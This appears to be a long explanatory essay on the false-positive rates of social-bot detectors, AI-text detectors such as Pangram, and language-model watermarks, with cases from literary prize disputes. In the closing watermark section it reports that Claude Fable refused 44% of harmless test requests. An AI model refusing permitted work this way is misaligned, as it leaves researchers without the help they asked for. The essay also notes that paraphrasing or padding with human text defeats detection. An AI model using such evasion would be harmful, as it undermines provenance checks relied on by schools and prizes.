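Testing a detector on essays from 2019 shows how often it wrongly flags writing from that year. Applying that rate to an essay from 2026 assumes that people still write the same way. Schnell doubts this because human writers adapt to AI tools. Students who read chatbot prose every day may pick up its phrases and paragraph structure without ever copying a sentence. If so, the false-positive rate on current essays rises while the rate on the 2019 essays stays the same.

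Some results suggest that detectors may wrongly flag newer human writing more often than older human writing, but none can settle the matter. Gemini 4 Carbon flagged 0.01% of Desai and colleagues' reliably human documents, but 0.5% of 812 recent news articles that Pangram had labelled as human. The extra flags could be errors on newer human prose, or they could be AI articles that Pangram had missed. Plagramme flagged 4% of thesis abstracts from 2020 and 2021 at Charles University in Prague, and 11% of those from 2023 to 2025. Al Ali and colleagues think the increase may reflect real use of AI. RAIDAR flagged 11% of comments in the Republican forum in 2019 and 22% in 2024, while Binoculars' rate there fell from 15% to 10%. Nobody knows which of the 2024 comments a person wrote, so comparing them with the 2019 comments cannot show why the two detectors disagree.

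Researchers can remove the doubt about authorship by having people write new texts under observation. Dycke and colleagues did this by logging the keystrokes of 99 participants, each of whom wrote one text without AI. This method also captures present-day style, but it is expensive. A detector that flagged none of 99 such texts could still have a false-positive rate of up to 3%, so a test of this size could not distinguish Pangram from a detector a hundred times worse. The writers also know they are being watched, and they are not the students or journalists whom a detector will later judge. As with the lists of politicians and Nobel laureates, researchers can be sure that the writers are human but less sure whom they represent.

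## Checking flagged cases one by one

A detector's error rate on lists of politicians or archives of old essays may not hold for the people in a study of election tweets or the entrants to a short-story prize. The most direct test in those settings is to take the cases the detector flagged and find out by other means whether they are bots or AI-generated text. This gives the detector's precision, the share of its flags that are correct, where it is actually being used.

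Gallwitz and Kreil wanted to check the accounts flagged in published Botometer studies one by one, but when they asked researchers for their lists of bots, only one team handed over its data. They therefore repeated a published count themselves for their first inspection.

### The followers of German parties

Keller and Klinger scored 838,026 followers of seven German parties and reported that the share of social bots rose from 7.1% to 9.9% during the 2017 election campaign. The higher figure equals about 83,000 bots. They named none of these accounts in their paper, and according to Gallwitz and Kreil, they could not supply a credible example when asked.

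In May 2019 Gallwitz and Kreil downloaded the parties' followers again and found 521,991 accounts that had tweeted at least once. They ran these through Botometer with Keller and Klinger's unusually high threshold of 0.76, and this time it classified 270,572 of them, or 51.8%, as bots. They sorted the flagged accounts by score and took every 2,500th, which gave them a sample of 109 that anyone could reproduce. For each account they checked the timing of its posts and the software that had sent them, then read its tweets and its exchanges with other users.

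Gallwitz and Kreil found no bots among the flagged accounts. More than a fifth of the accounts had tweeted exactly once, and they found that any new account with a single tweet got a bot score close to the maximum. One of these accounts belonged to a woman who had asked Microsoft for help with her account in 2017 and never got an answer. Many other flagged accounts had been silent for months or years. The local branch of the Christian Democrats in Villingen-Schwenningen often shared its Facebook and Instagram posts on Twitter with those sites' "Tweet" button. Six people had sent a tweet from a mobile game, which typically rewards players for announcing their progress.

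The sample is large enough to show that nearly all the flags were wrong. If none of the 109 accounts is a bot, then at most about 2.7% of all the flagged accounts, or 7,300, are bots (with 95% confidence). A looser definition of a bot could include partly automated accounts, such as the party branch, the six players and one Instagram user whom Gallwitz and Kreil also describe, but these make up only 7% of the sample.

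Gallwitz and Kreil go on to say that the best guess for the number of bots among the followers is zero. That is a claim about all the followers, and they did not inspect any of the 251,419 that Botometer had not flagged. To cover these they assume that Botometer does no worse than a random number generator on this population. The assumption sounds modest, but it may be wrong. Botometer scored 51.8% of the followers above 0.76, whereas only 20% of the bots in Rauchfleisch and Kaiser's combined data scored that high. If the bots among the followers resembled those, Botometer flagged humans more readily than bots, and most of the bots were in the half that nobody looked at. The upper limit for the prevalence π then follows from

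π × 0.20 ≤ 0.027 × 0.518

and comes to about 7%, or 37,000 accounts. This happens to be close to Keller and Klinger's figure from before the campaign. The inspection removes the reason for believing the 9.9%, but it can't supply the true number.

### Doctors, dog owners and a job feed

Only Dunn and colleagues, who had studied how often American Twitter users came across vaccine-critical tweets from bots, shared their list. They had scored 5,124,906 accounts that had tweeted about vaccines and counted as bots the 197,971 (3.9%) that scored above the middle of the scale. Every account had tweeted about vaccines recently, so the sample included few of the silent accounts that Botometer tended to flag.

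Gallwitz and Kreil took every 1,500th account on the list, 132 in all. Eleven no longer existed. They tried to identify who ran the other 121, using LinkedIn, photographs and the websites of hospitals and universities. Many were health professionals writing under their own names, among them a trauma surgeon, a paediatrician in California and a former director at the World Health Organization. The sample also included an agricultural newspaper from Wisconsin. At least two people were on the list because they had retweeted an appeal that contained the word "vaccinations" and sought a blood donor for a sick Golden Retriever.

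Of the 121 accounts, 116 showed no sign of automation and five used some. Of those five, a hospital doctor posted through a commercial service, a Dutch website announced research jobs, one account linked to articles about pitbulls, one linked to articles about air travel, and one retweeted everything tagged #GreenEnergy. None of the five spread criticism of vaccines. Precision was therefore about 4% under the broad definition of a bot and zero under the strict one, so the dispute over definitions hardly matters here.

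Gallwitz and Kreil also cite two studies whose researchers had checked Botometer's results before using them. In a study of the Twitter debate about masks, He and colleagues examined 500 randomly chosen users. Botometer had flagged 29, but the researchers found no bots, only some very active people. This is the most informative of the four checks because it also covers unflagged accounts. It limits the share of bots in that debate to about 0.6%, and it shows that even when Botometer flags 5.8% of accounts, every flag can be wrong. In the other study, Poddar and colleagues examined 68 accounts with high scores among 675 people who had tweeted about vaccines. One automatically shared articles from a personal blog, and the other 67 were human.

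### The replies

Cresci and colleagues, who include two of Botometer's developers, reject Gallwitz and Kreil's inspection of the party followers altogether. They object that the pair used a different version of Botometer and a different set of accounts from Keller and Klinger. They also object that the pair inspected only 0.04% of the accounts, ignored those that Twitter had suspended, and labelled cross-posters as human without publishing any labelling rules.

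The 0.04% matters little, since the uncertainty depends on how many accounts someone inspects and hardly at all on how many there are. The objection about versions and accounts is sound. Twenty months had passed, and any bots that Twitter had removed in the meantime were no longer among the followers, so nobody can say what Keller and Klinger's 83,000 accounts were. But this defence also casts doubt on the original study. If the measured share can jump from 9.9% to 51.8% largely because the program has changed, it is hard to see how a rise from 7.1% to 9.9% could be meaningful.

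Cresci and colleagues also call it "simply false" that none of the accounts in Keller and Klinger's list was a bot. But Gallwitz and Kreil made that claim about their own 109 accounts, and Cresci and colleagues added Keller and Klinger's names in brackets when quoting it.

For the vaccine study, Gallwitz and Kreil left the 11 missing accounts out of the sample, contrary to the critics' claim that they assumed suspended accounts were human. They then applied the proportion of humans among the remaining 121 to the whole list and estimated that 190,000 people had been wrongly flagged. This treats the missing accounts as if they were like the rest. If all 11 had been bots, 116 of the 132 flagged accounts would still have been human, and the estimate would fall to about 174,000.

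A more serious difficulty is that accounts that work together often look normal when someone inspects them individually. Yang and colleagues make this point in the Botometer team's own handbook chapter, though not against Gallwitz and Kreil. If one operator runs a hundred accounts with different names and opinions, someone can detect this only by comparing the accounts and seeing that they retweet the same posts within the same few seconds. Someone who reads them one at a time would probably call them human. This could have happened with a few quiet party followers, though not with the trauma surgeon. But the difficulty doesn't defend Botometer, which also scored accounts one at a time.

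The critics are more convincing against Gallwitz and Kreil's most sweeping claim, that they have yet to see one credible example of a malicious social bot. Cresci and colleagues reply that platforms have used detectors from research projects to remove large numbers of malicious accounts. Platforms have also removed bots after studies identified them, and some of their independent removals largely matched researchers' findings, for instance on cryptocurrency promotion. In 2014 the US Securities and Exchange Commission warned investors about stock manipulation on social media after earlier research on bots. These cases are unlikely to all be mistakes.

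This evidence is still weaker than a hand inspection with a published list. In the same article, Cresci and colleagues count platform removals among the proxies that make bot labels less reliable. Most of the successes they describe involve groups of accounts acting together, which researchers found by comparing accounts. They also include the 9–15% estimate for Twitter as a whole among the findings that have held up, citing platforms' public statements and transparency reports, but that estimate came from Botometer. The exposure of real botnets does not make the accounts flagged in an election study any more likely to belong to one.

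Both sides agree on the remedy. Cresci and colleagues recommend that researchers always check a subset of a detector's results by hand, write down the criteria and share the labels. Gallwitz and Kreil would disregard any bot count that comes without a list of the accounts.

### What a finished text leaves behind

All these inspections were possible because an account leaves evidence besides its words. It has a posting rhythm and a list of contacts, Twitter recorded which software sent each tweet, and sometimes a hospital's website confirms that the person exists. A finished story or essay comes with no such evidence. The identity check that settled most of the vaccine cases doesn't help either, because nobody doubts that the author of a disputed story is a real person, only whether that person wrote the text or used AI to generate it.

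In July 2026, a reader accused the blogger Freddie deBoer of having used AI for a year-old essay and pointed to one section in particular. In *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken*, deBoer (2026) reports that Pangram labelled that section of about 300 words "100% AI" and the whole essay of about 5,000 words "100% human", both with high confidence. When he cut the section into smaller pieces, Pangram labelled those human as well.

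The three results do not necessarily mean that the program malfunctioned, because a longer text contains more evidence and the neighbouring paragraphs can change how the program classifies a passage. But deBoer points out that Pangram's percentage is supposed to be the share of the text that a model wrote, and the 300-word section is 6% of his essay. If a model wrote the section, the essay should have been rated 94% human, and if not, the section should have passed. He also found that he could hide AI text from Pangram by surrounding it with human text, so the clean result for the whole essay does not show that he wrote the section. Only deBoer knows for certain whether he did, and he saw at once that his word would not convince anyone else.

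A flagged passage is weaker evidence if the accuser found it by searching the writer's archive. A writer with a thousand such essays online has published nearly 17,000 passages of 300 words. At a false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000, a detector would wrongly flag one or two of them, so a reader who searches the whole archive will probably find a flagged passage even if the writer never used AI.

### The Caine Prize

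In October 2026 the Zimbabwean writer Simbarashe Kundizeza won the $10,000 Caine Prize for African Writing with "The Blue Fighter". Days later, Vauhini Vara reported in *The Atlantic* that Pangram had flagged the whole story as AI-generated, except for an excerpt from another author's poem. Kundizeza denied this, according to the Associated Press report *Zimbabwe's Caine Prize winner rejects claim he used AI* (Mutsaka, 2026). He called the story entirely his own and suggested that detection software was biased against African writers. He also rejected the argument that the story differed too much from his earlier work, saying that writers can change their style and improve over five years.

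The linguist Emily Bender (2026) used the case in *Pangram is not an oracle* to explain what claims about a detector's accuracy can and can't support. She argues that overall accuracy means little without both error rates, and she criticises Pangram for publishing case studies that report only one of them. In one, the detector missed 2 of 1,000 texts from a new model, and in another it had no false positives on 25,996 student essays. She finds the second result suspicious, since perfect scores often mean that test data got into the training data. In her view, the worst case study is the one headed "AI is Writing Prize-Winning Fiction", whose only evidence was Pangram's own scores for the stories.

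The objection to the headline is right, because a detector cannot confirm its own flags. Suspicion of perfect scores is usually reasonable, but the detector also raised no false flags on the authors' own words in scanned books that had never existed in digital form, and contamination can't explain that. The company's two case studies are also less misleading than Bender suggests, because a reader can combine them to get both error rates.

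Her point about single cases still holds, even if Pangram is a good detector. Applying a published false-positive rate to "The Blue Fighter" assumes that the detector is as likely to wrongly flag a literary story by a Zimbabwean writer in 2025 as an essay by an American student. That may well be true, but it needs to be checked.

*Pangram works, please stop committing fraud* (Whitcomb, 2026) reports a test that the blogger Cremieux ran on the *Pan African Review* after a contributor had argued there that detectors penalise Africans for their careful, formal English. Pangram flagged none of 150 articles from before 2024. The flags began in 2024 and increased in 2025 and 2026, and the articles that Pangram labelled entirely AI-generated included the contributor's own. Pangram's chief executive, Max Spero, said that the company had not trained on the journal. Whitcomb also ran 80,000 of his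 own words through the program, mostly from two unpublished novels written years before ChatGPT, and got no flags.

He is scathing about people who announce false positives without producing the text. One claimed that Pangram had flagged her papers from 2016 but did not link to them when Spero asked. Another, whom Spero accused of altering a screenshot of the results, has deleted the post. These cases are a good reason to ignore complaints that come without the text, but they are not evidence about any other flag. Whitcomb's own novels, as he admits, test only one person's style. The journal is a better control because it directly tests the charge of bias. Zero flags in 150 articles rule out a false-positive rate above about 2%. That limit is far below the 61% that Liang and colleagues found for the detectors of 2023, but far above 1 in 10,000. The result also comes from articles rather than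 short stories.

### Drafts and the author's word

The Caine Prize opened a review on 11 October and announced a month later that the award stood. Its staff interviewed Kundizeza, the judges and *The Shallow Tales Review*, the magazine that first published the story. An independent forensic investigator analysed the metadata of four Word drafts, which had up to 27 hours of writing and editing between them. Kundizeza and the magazine documented the story's development from April to June 2025, including his correspondence with the poet who had inspired it. The review found no evidence of generative AI, and the board added that detection tools alone cannot reliably establish who wrote a text. Kundizeza told the Associated Press that he was relieved (Mutsaka, 2026, *Caine Prize clears Zimbabwean author of AI writing allegations*).

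Drafts are the closest equivalent to an account's posting history, but they come from the author, whereas Gallwitz and Kreil got posting times and client software from Twitter. Word's metadata record when a document was open and for how long, but not where its sentences came from. A person who copies a chatbot's story by hand over several evenings therefore leaves a trail similar to that of someone who wrote it. Correspondence with other people is harder to invent afterwards, and a log of every keystroke, like the one Dycke and colleagues kept, would be better still. However, few writers keep such a log, and they can't create one after an accusation.

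Even so, drafts are some evidence of authorship, because honest authors can usually produce them and dishonest ones often can't. Suppose that 5% of the stories submitted to a prize are AI-written, that the detector catches 99.7% of them, and that AI users can show convincing drafts one tenth as often as honest authors. The chance that a flagged story is AI-written then depends on the detector's false positive rate, which nobody has measured for this kind of fiction.

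| False-positive rate for such stories | After the flag | After convincing drafts as well |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99.8% | 98% |
| 1% | 84% | 34% |

Readers who trust the false-positive rate in the first row will think the jury naive, while those who trust the second will think it was right to clear the writer. Large tests on other kinds of English prose favour a rate near the first row's. If the rate for this kind of fiction is higher, the drafts matter much more. A prize would settle more by checking how often the detector flags its winners from before ChatGPT than by holding another round of interviews.

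The Commonwealth Short Story Prize had been through the same dispute in the spring, over "The Serpent in the Grove" by the Trinidadian writer Jamir Nazir. At first its organisers said that all the shortlisted writers had stated that they used no AI, and that the foundation had confirmed this. The New Statesman's *Art against the machine* (2026) asked how the foundation could have confirmed it, and proposed that prizes run a program such as Pangram on their candidates and give flagged stories to human experts. A signed statement makes a later sanction easier to justify, but it does little to distinguish honest writers from dishonest ones, since both will sign.

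After a month's investigation, the foundation cleared all its regional winners. *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize Update* (Farook, 2026), written by the foundation's director-general, lists interviews, working drafts, time-stamped documents and notes as the evidence. The inquiry did not examine the flag itself, because the foundation had not used any detector, citing concerns about ownership of unpublished work and consent to share it. Those concerns are a good reason not to upload more than 7,800 entries, but a poor reason to leave the detector out of an inquiry into a few winning stories that had already appeared in print.

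### A second detector and expert readers

People sometimes check one program's flag by asking another program. According to the Associated Press' *AI controversy swirls around writer from Trinidad and Tobago* (2026), the publisher of Nazir's story announced that it had asked Claude, a general-purpose chatbot, whether the story was AI-generated. Sigrid Rausing, who publishes the magazine *Granta*, acknowledged the irony of relying on AI to reveal AI text, as quoted in Global Voices' *The serpent in the code* (2026). Desai and colleagues later gave the idea some support, finding that the newest general models rarely mislabel human writing as AI-generated under a fixed test procedure. However, an improvised question in a chat window has no known error rate, so nobody can say how reliable the answer is.

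Flags from two detectors are also much weaker evidence than they seem if the detectors make the same mistakes. In Liang and colleagues' test, all seven detectors wrongly flagged the same 18 TOEFL essays, whereas independent errors would have produced at most about 3 such cases. The essays' low perplexity probably misled all seven. Pangram and GPTZero, both trained classifiers, may share blind spots too. Disagreement is no easier to interpret, as with the newspaper articles on which the two programs differed.

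The right human readers are a more promising second opinion. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) gave freelancers 300 English non-fiction articles to judge. Half came from American publications such as *National Geographic*, and language models had written the other half under the same titles. The articles came in five batches of 60. In the later batches, the researchers tried to make the AI text harder to spot by paraphrasing it, by using o1-pro, a stronger model, and finally by telling o1-pro to avoid every giveaway the readers had named.

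Four freelancers who seldom or never used language models for writing took part in the first batch only. They caught 57% of the AI articles and wrongly accused 52% of the human ones, which is guessing. Their average confidence was 4 out of 5. Five others, who used such models constantly for editing and copywriting, did far better without any training:

| | AI articles caught | Human articles wrongly flagged |
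|---|---|---|
| Reader 1 | 96.7% | 6.7% |
| Reader 2 | 88.0% | 12.0% |
| Reader 3 | 59.3% | 2.0% |
| Reader 4 | 97.3% | 6.0% |
| Reader 5 | 93.3% | 1.3% |
| Majority of the five | 99.3% | 0% |
| Pangram | 98.0% | 2.0% |
| GPTZero | 85.3% | 0.7% |

The majority of the five readers misjudged one article in 300, taking an AI text for human. Individual readers were much less reliable. Reader 3 had done well until o1-pro began to use contractions and slang. The reader took these for signs of a person and missed every article in the final batch. The vote worked because the five noticed different things. One looked for stock names such as Emily and Sarah, another considered how natural the quotations sounded, and a third checked whether details had a purpose.

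A panel like this has an advantage over any program because its members can give reasons, which the accused author can answer. But the reasons can be bad. Nearly a third of the explanations behind false accusations mentioned vocabulary, usually because a human journalist had written "crucial" or "delve". The evidence is also weaker than the headline result suggests. Russell and colleagues recruited the last four experts to resemble the first, who had done very well. The panel falsely flagged none of the 150 human articles, but its true rate of false flags could still be 2%. The articles were professionally edited American journalism, and the AI models date from 2024. Nobody has shown that the same five experts could distinguish human-written Caribbean fiction from the output of 2026 models.

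Literary judges are not necessarily good at recognizing AI-generated text. Farook emphasizes that at least seven people read each winning story and expresses confidence in the judges' discernment. But in Russell and colleagues' experiment, the readers who detected AI text well had long practice with language models, and those who were only guessing felt nearly as sure of themselves. An expert's judgment is also not independent if they already know that Pangram flagged the story. For an independent second opinion, prize organizers could mix the story with similar ones, including some known to be written by humans, and see whether expert readers pick it out.

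### From description to insult

Hand inspection depends on the people who raise a suspicion trying to find out what is true. On Twitter this became less common over time. For *You are a Bot!* (2023), Assenmacher, Fröhling and Wagner collected more than 9 million English replies from 2007 to 2022 in which one user accused another of being a bot. They trained a language model on the replies from each period to see which words people used in the same way as "bot". Up to 2016 these included "software", "script" and "machine". From 2017 they were "troll", "idiot" and "moron".

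The targets changed as well. In the early years, users mostly accused accounts that posted the same thing repeatedly or companies that sent standard answers to complaints. By 2021, 13 of the 20 largest groups of accusations concerned politics, such as vaccination or the contest between Trump and Biden. The accused accounts' Botometer scores dropped sharply at the beginning of 2017. Before that year, users who drew more accusations had somewhat higher scores (a correlation of 0.23), but afterwards the correlation nearly vanished (0.08). Botometer is a doubtful measure, but the wording of the accusations also suggests a shift away from bot-like accounts. Assenmacher and colleagues conclude that researchers should not use such accusations as labels for training detectors.

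No comparable study exists for "AI-written". People still mostly use the phrase literally, but they have begun to use it to judge the person too. Whitcomb calls undisclosed AI writing fraud, while the Radical Books Collective, which organises book clubs and literary events, described the accusations against Kundizeza, Nazir and two other writers as "digital lynchings" of Black authors. Bender likewise sees racism that software makes look objective.

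That charge does not require a biased detector. Pangram's false-positive rate may be roughly the same for everyone, as results for the *Pan African Review* articles and Isley and colleagues' applicants suggest. Even so, if readers check prize-winning stories by African and Caribbean writers more often than those by others, African and Caribbean writers will receive more of the false flags. Nobody has counted who gets checked. The stakes are also higher than they were on Twitter, where a person whom strangers called a bot could ignore it and keep posting. A writer accused of using AI can lose a prize or a book contract, and has to prove how they wrote a story that they finished a year earlier.

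## Watermarks, where the false-positive rate can be set in advance

Nobody knows how often Pangram wrongly flags short stories by Zimbabwean writers, because nobody has run it on a large set of such stories known to be written by people. A watermark test's false-positive rate can be calculated without such a set. The developer of a language model uses a secret key to plant a statistical pattern in the model's output, and anyone with the key can check text for it. Text from people or other models matches the pattern only by chance, and the probability of a chance match can be calculated mathematically.

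### How the pattern gets into the text

In *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023), Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues describe the scheme on which much later work builds. In the version with a secret key, the software goes through four steps for every token:

1. It feeds the key and the previous token or tokens into a hash function, which returns a number that looks random but is always the same for the same input.
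2. With this number it splits the vocabulary at random into a green list, which holds a share γ of all tokens, and a red list.
3. It raises the model's raw score for every green token by a fixed amount, δ.
4. It draws the next token from the resulting probabilities.

The lists change with the preceding words, so the model does not favour any word throughout a text. If many words would fit, the bonus often leads the model to choose a green one. If only one fits, as with "Obama" after "Barack", its score is so far above the others that the bonus almost never changes the choice. Predictable text therefore contains little of the pattern.

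The test requires the key but not the model. It rebuilds the green list at each position and counts the green tokens. In a text of T tokens by someone who doesn't know the key, each token has a probability γ of being green, so the expected count is γT. The test measures how far the actual count lies above that, in standard deviations:

z = (count − γT) ÷ √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Suppose a text has 200 tokens, γ is 0.25 and 80 tokens are green. Unmarked text would have 50 green tokens on average, with a standard deviation of 6.1, so z is 30 ÷ 6.1, or about 4.9. If the counts follow a bell curve, about 1 in 2 million unmarked texts would score at least this high. A threshold of z = 4 gives a false-positive rate of about 3 in 100,000, and raising the threshold lowers the rate.

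In one of Kirchenbauer and colleagues' experiments, with half the vocabulary green and δ = 2, the detector caught 98.4% of watermarked passages of about 200 tokens at this threshold. Most of the misses were predictable passages, often ones the model had reproduced almost word for word from its training data.

### What the key replaces

A company that sells a learned detector has to collect human writing to set the threshold, and a threshold set on academic essays may not hold for recipes. With a watermark, the randomness comes from the key instead of the writer. Because the key is chosen without regard to the text, a student with a small English vocabulary should be no more likely to hit green tokens than a novelist. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) makes the same point about the high error rates that researchers found for non-native writers in 2023,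 which came from programs that judge style and do not carry over to a test for a key.

The key also gets around Sadasivan and colleagues' theoretical limit on detection, which depends on how much AI text differs from human text. A watermark test examines the text together with the key, and the two can be strongly related even if the text alone looks exactly like human writing. The base-rate calculation still applies.

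### SynthID-Text and the marks now in use

Google's SynthID-Text, which Dathathri and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2024, picks each token through a knockout tournament. As *Watermark Claims Under Test* (Desyatirikov, 2026) defines it, a tournament of m rounds starts with 2^m candidate tokens drawn from the model's own probabilities, so a likely token can enter many times. In each round, every candidate gets a 0 or a 1 computed from a secret key, the candidate and a few preceding tokens. A 1 beats a 0, ties are broken at random, and the last candidate left becomes the next token.

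In the "non-distortionary" mode, each word is chosen as often, averaged over all possible keys, as it would be without the watermark. A second mode produces a stronger signal but lowers quality somewhat. The simplest detector recalculates the zeros and ones for a finished text and averages them. The expected average is one half for unmarked text and higher for marked text. A text of 200 tokens with nine rounds per token gives 1,800 values, so z = 4 corresponds to an average of about 0.547.

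Google tested the method on nearly 20 million live answers from its chatbot, Gemini, and found no statistically significant difference in thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings between marked and unmarked answers. Nemecek and colleagues point out that Google ran the test itself, published only totals and used a mode that preserves quality by design. The test also did not measure false positives, only whether users liked the answers.

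Google has used SynthID-Text in Gemini since 2024. According to Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026), Claude uses a version of the same method. Anthropic began with models released from 2 August 2026 and has since extended the watermark to older ones, including Claude Opus 3 and Claude Haiku 4.5 (Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* has the full list). OpenAI announced in October that it would watermark text from ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex in the European Union, as Southern (2026) reports in *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In*. Its method, textGrain, limits how much the key can determine word choice, which makes the model's answers less repetitive. *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (2026) analyses how this limit makes the watermark harder to detect.

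These marks are much weaker than the one in Kirchenbauer and colleagues' experiment. Nemecek and colleagues tested the public version of SynthID-Text on two open models at a false-positive rate of 1%. It caught 39% of marked prose passages at 200 tokens and 56–59% at 400 tokens. On computer code, the ROC-AUC was 0.55 and 0.57, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. OpenAI's test caught about 80% of 200-token passages at the same false-positive rate, according to *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026).

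A false-positive rate of 1% is a hundred times what Pangram promised, and far too high for accusing anyone. If the scores of marked and unmarked passages follow bell curves of equal width, lowering the rate to 1 in 10,000 would cut the share of marked passages caught from 39% to about 5% for the open version of SynthID-Text, and from 80% to about 29% for OpenAI's watermark. Pangram missed no more than about 3% of the unedited AI passages in Jabarian and Imas's test. So far, the watermarks in use have a false-positive rate that follows from theory, but they miss far more AI text than the best learned detector.

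### When human text does not behave like coin tosses

The formula for z treats each token as an independent toss of a weighted coin. Kirchenbauer and colleagues checked their false-positive rate on only about 500 human texts per setting, too few to confirm a rate of 3 in 100,000. In *Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models*, Fernandez, Chaffin and colleagues (2023) ran a million tests on unmarked text, using ten keys on each of 100,000 Wikipedia passages of 256 tokens in several languages. They found far more false positives than the formula predicts. One human text, an entry on a genus of insects that consisted largely of repeated formatting, had a p-value of 10⁻²¹ under the formula.

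Repetition explains this result. The same word after the same context is always green or always red, so the test counts a phrase that occurs 40 times as 40 independent results when it is only one. If a human text of 200 tokens repeats one pair of words 40 times, and γ is again 0.25, the second word of the pair is green under one key in four. Under those keys, the other 160 tokens add about 40 green ones by chance, which gives 80 in total and a z of 4.9. About half of those keys would give a count of at least 80, so a score that should occur once in 2 million tries would occur under roughly one key in eight.

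Kirchenbauer and colleagues had foreseen the problem and suggested ignoring repeats. Fernandez and colleagues showed that this works if the test also uses the exact binomial distribution instead of the bell curve. For 80 green tokens out of 200, the exact probability is about 1 in 450,000, while the bell curve gives 1 in 2 million. With both changes, the measured false-positive rates matched the theory almost perfectly, except in a variant that uses the same green list at every position.

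### One key instead of the average key

The theoretical false-positive rate is an average over all possible keys, but a company has to pick one, or a few. If a key happens to colour the words of many stock phrases green, everyone who uses those phrases gets a slightly higher score. Skipping repeats within a single text doesn't help, because people repeat these phrases from one document to the next.

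*Are AI Watermarks Valid?* (2026) tested 1,000 keys on several kinds of text to measure how much their false-positive rates differ when the target is 1%. Each table cell gives the average rate over all keys and, in brackets, the share of keys with a rate above 1.5%.

| Kind of text | Kirchenbauer and colleagues' scheme | SynthID-Base | SynthID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 1.00% (0.1%) | 1.00% (0%) | 1.12% (0%) |
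| Wikipedia | 1.03% (8.5%) | 1.00% (0.1%) | 0.40% (0%) |
| Scientific papers | 1.05% (16.8%) | 1.00% (2.1%) | 2.04% (95.3%) |
| Code | 1.13% (23.8%) | 0.99% (5.1%) | 34.12% (100%) |

For Kirchenbauer and colleagues' scheme, the average false-positive rates are close to the target, but on code almost a quarter of the keys miss it by a wide margin. *TextSeal* (2026), a newer scheme, had the same problem, although its developers had checked its calibration on a million Wikipedia passages. On code, 25% of its keys had false-positive rates above 1.5%. A developer can test keys on human text and discard bad ones before use, but that requires the samples of human writing that the key was supposed to make unnecessary. This check is still easier than validating a learned detector, because the theory already gives the approximate false-positive rate.

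The last column shows a much bigger failure. Under every key, the detector listed as "SynthID" flagged about a third of human-written code as watermarked, while the one listed as "SynthID-Base" almost exactly matched the target rate. One would expect a trained scorer to fail like this on material unlike its training data, and Google's public release of SynthID-Text includes a trained detector as well as the simple average. A trained scorer learns from examples how much weight to give each piece of evidence. This can make it more sensitive, but its false-positive rate then depends on those examples, and someone has to measure it on each kind of text, as with Pangram or Botometer.

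### Many keys, many passages

Every additional key gives a human text another chance to match. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest that a developer could switch between several keys to make the pattern harder to work out, but warn that the test must then correct for the number of keys. *Multi-use LLM Watermarking and the False Detection Problem* (2025) proves that when each user has a separate key, the upper limit on false positives rises with the number of keys. If a company gave 1,000 customers a key each and tested a text against all of them at a false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000 per key, a human text would have about a 9.5% chance of matching at least one. To keep the overall rate at 1 in 10,000, the company would have to set the rate for each key at 1 in 10 million, and only a long or strongly marked text could then be detected.

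The chance of a false positive also grows when a school checks essays against the detectors of several AI companies. With ten detectors, each with a 1% false-positive rate, the school would wrongly flag almost a tenth of honest essays. Searching a long document for the stretch with the highest score also raises the chance, because it amounts to running thousands of tests on one text.

Some watermarks carry a message, such as a model version, and their tests check for any valid message. *Lagrange Interpolation-Based Multi-Bit Watermark for Large Language Models* (2025) compares the theoretical upper limit on such a test's false-positive rate with the rate measured on 6,791 human texts. The measured rate exceeded the limit in seven of eight settings. At a target of 1%, it stayed below the target, but the gap between the measured rate and the limit widened as the threshold became stricter. Accusations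 need strict thresholds, and a sample of 6,791 texts is too small to measure rates much below 1 in 7,000.

### What outsiders can check

Few outsiders can check any of this on the systems in use, because the companies decide who may use their detectors. Nemecek and colleagues found that no provider had published how it calibrates its detector. They argue that the companies could easily release the scores their detectors use to classify text, along with matching samples of watermarked and unwatermarked text.

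Desyatirikov tested from outside whether Claude's text carries a mark. He asked the model to write a number and then pick one of four fruits, because under a keyed mark the preceding digits should tilt the choice in a consistent direction. A published version of this test found nothing in ten configurations on Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic says is marked. A redesigned version found that the share of one fruit varied by 57 percentage points with the last digit, against 7 and 12 points for two Claude models that were then unmarked. The result was inconclusive by his own rules because Fable had refused 44% of the requests, and had refused more often for some numbers than for others. After Anthropic added the mark to one of the other two models, Claude Sonnet 5, its figure rose from 12 to 47 points. This is good evidence of a mark, although an unmarked open model reached 59 points in the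 same test and Claude Haiku 4.5 showed no clear effect even after Anthropic had listed it as marked. Measuring the detector's error rates would require access to the detector.

A correct match can also mislead. Anthropic says a mark shows only that Claude was probably involved at some point. If an author writes a story in Shona and has Claude translate it into English, the translation carries the mark, because Claude chose every English word. If Claude only proofreads the story, it usually contributes too few words for the test to detect. The test therefore can't reliably enforce a ban on all use of AI, which would cover both cases, or a ban on having AI write the story, which would cover neither.

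### Why a count of marks is not a count of AI text

Each company's test detects only text from that company's watermarked models. Watermarks are also harder to detect in short, edited or paraphrased passages. In OpenAI's tests, the detection rate fell from about 80% to 17% after a quarter of the words were changed.

A watermark gives the Rogan-Gladen formula a good value for the false-positive rate but leaves the sensitivity unknown. Suppose that AI wrote 30% of a collection of essays, that half of those AI-written essays came from a model with OpenAI's watermark, and that students changed a quarter of the words in half of the watermarked essays. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the test flags about 8% of the collection. With the published sensitivity of 80%, the formula then estimates that AI wrote 9% of the essays, less than a third of the true share. Finding the right sensitivity would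 require knowing which models the students had used and how much they had edited.

Once the researcher has subtracted the expected false positives, the flagged share gives a lower limit for the amount of AI text. Comparisons over time are riskier. When Anthropic extended the mark to older models in the autumn of 2026, the share of marked texts would have risen even if people had used Claude as before. OpenAI's decision to mark ChatGPT's text only in the EU would similarly make Europeans look like heavier users than Americans. Botometer counts had the same weakness, since a new version of the program could suddenly change the number of bots it counted.

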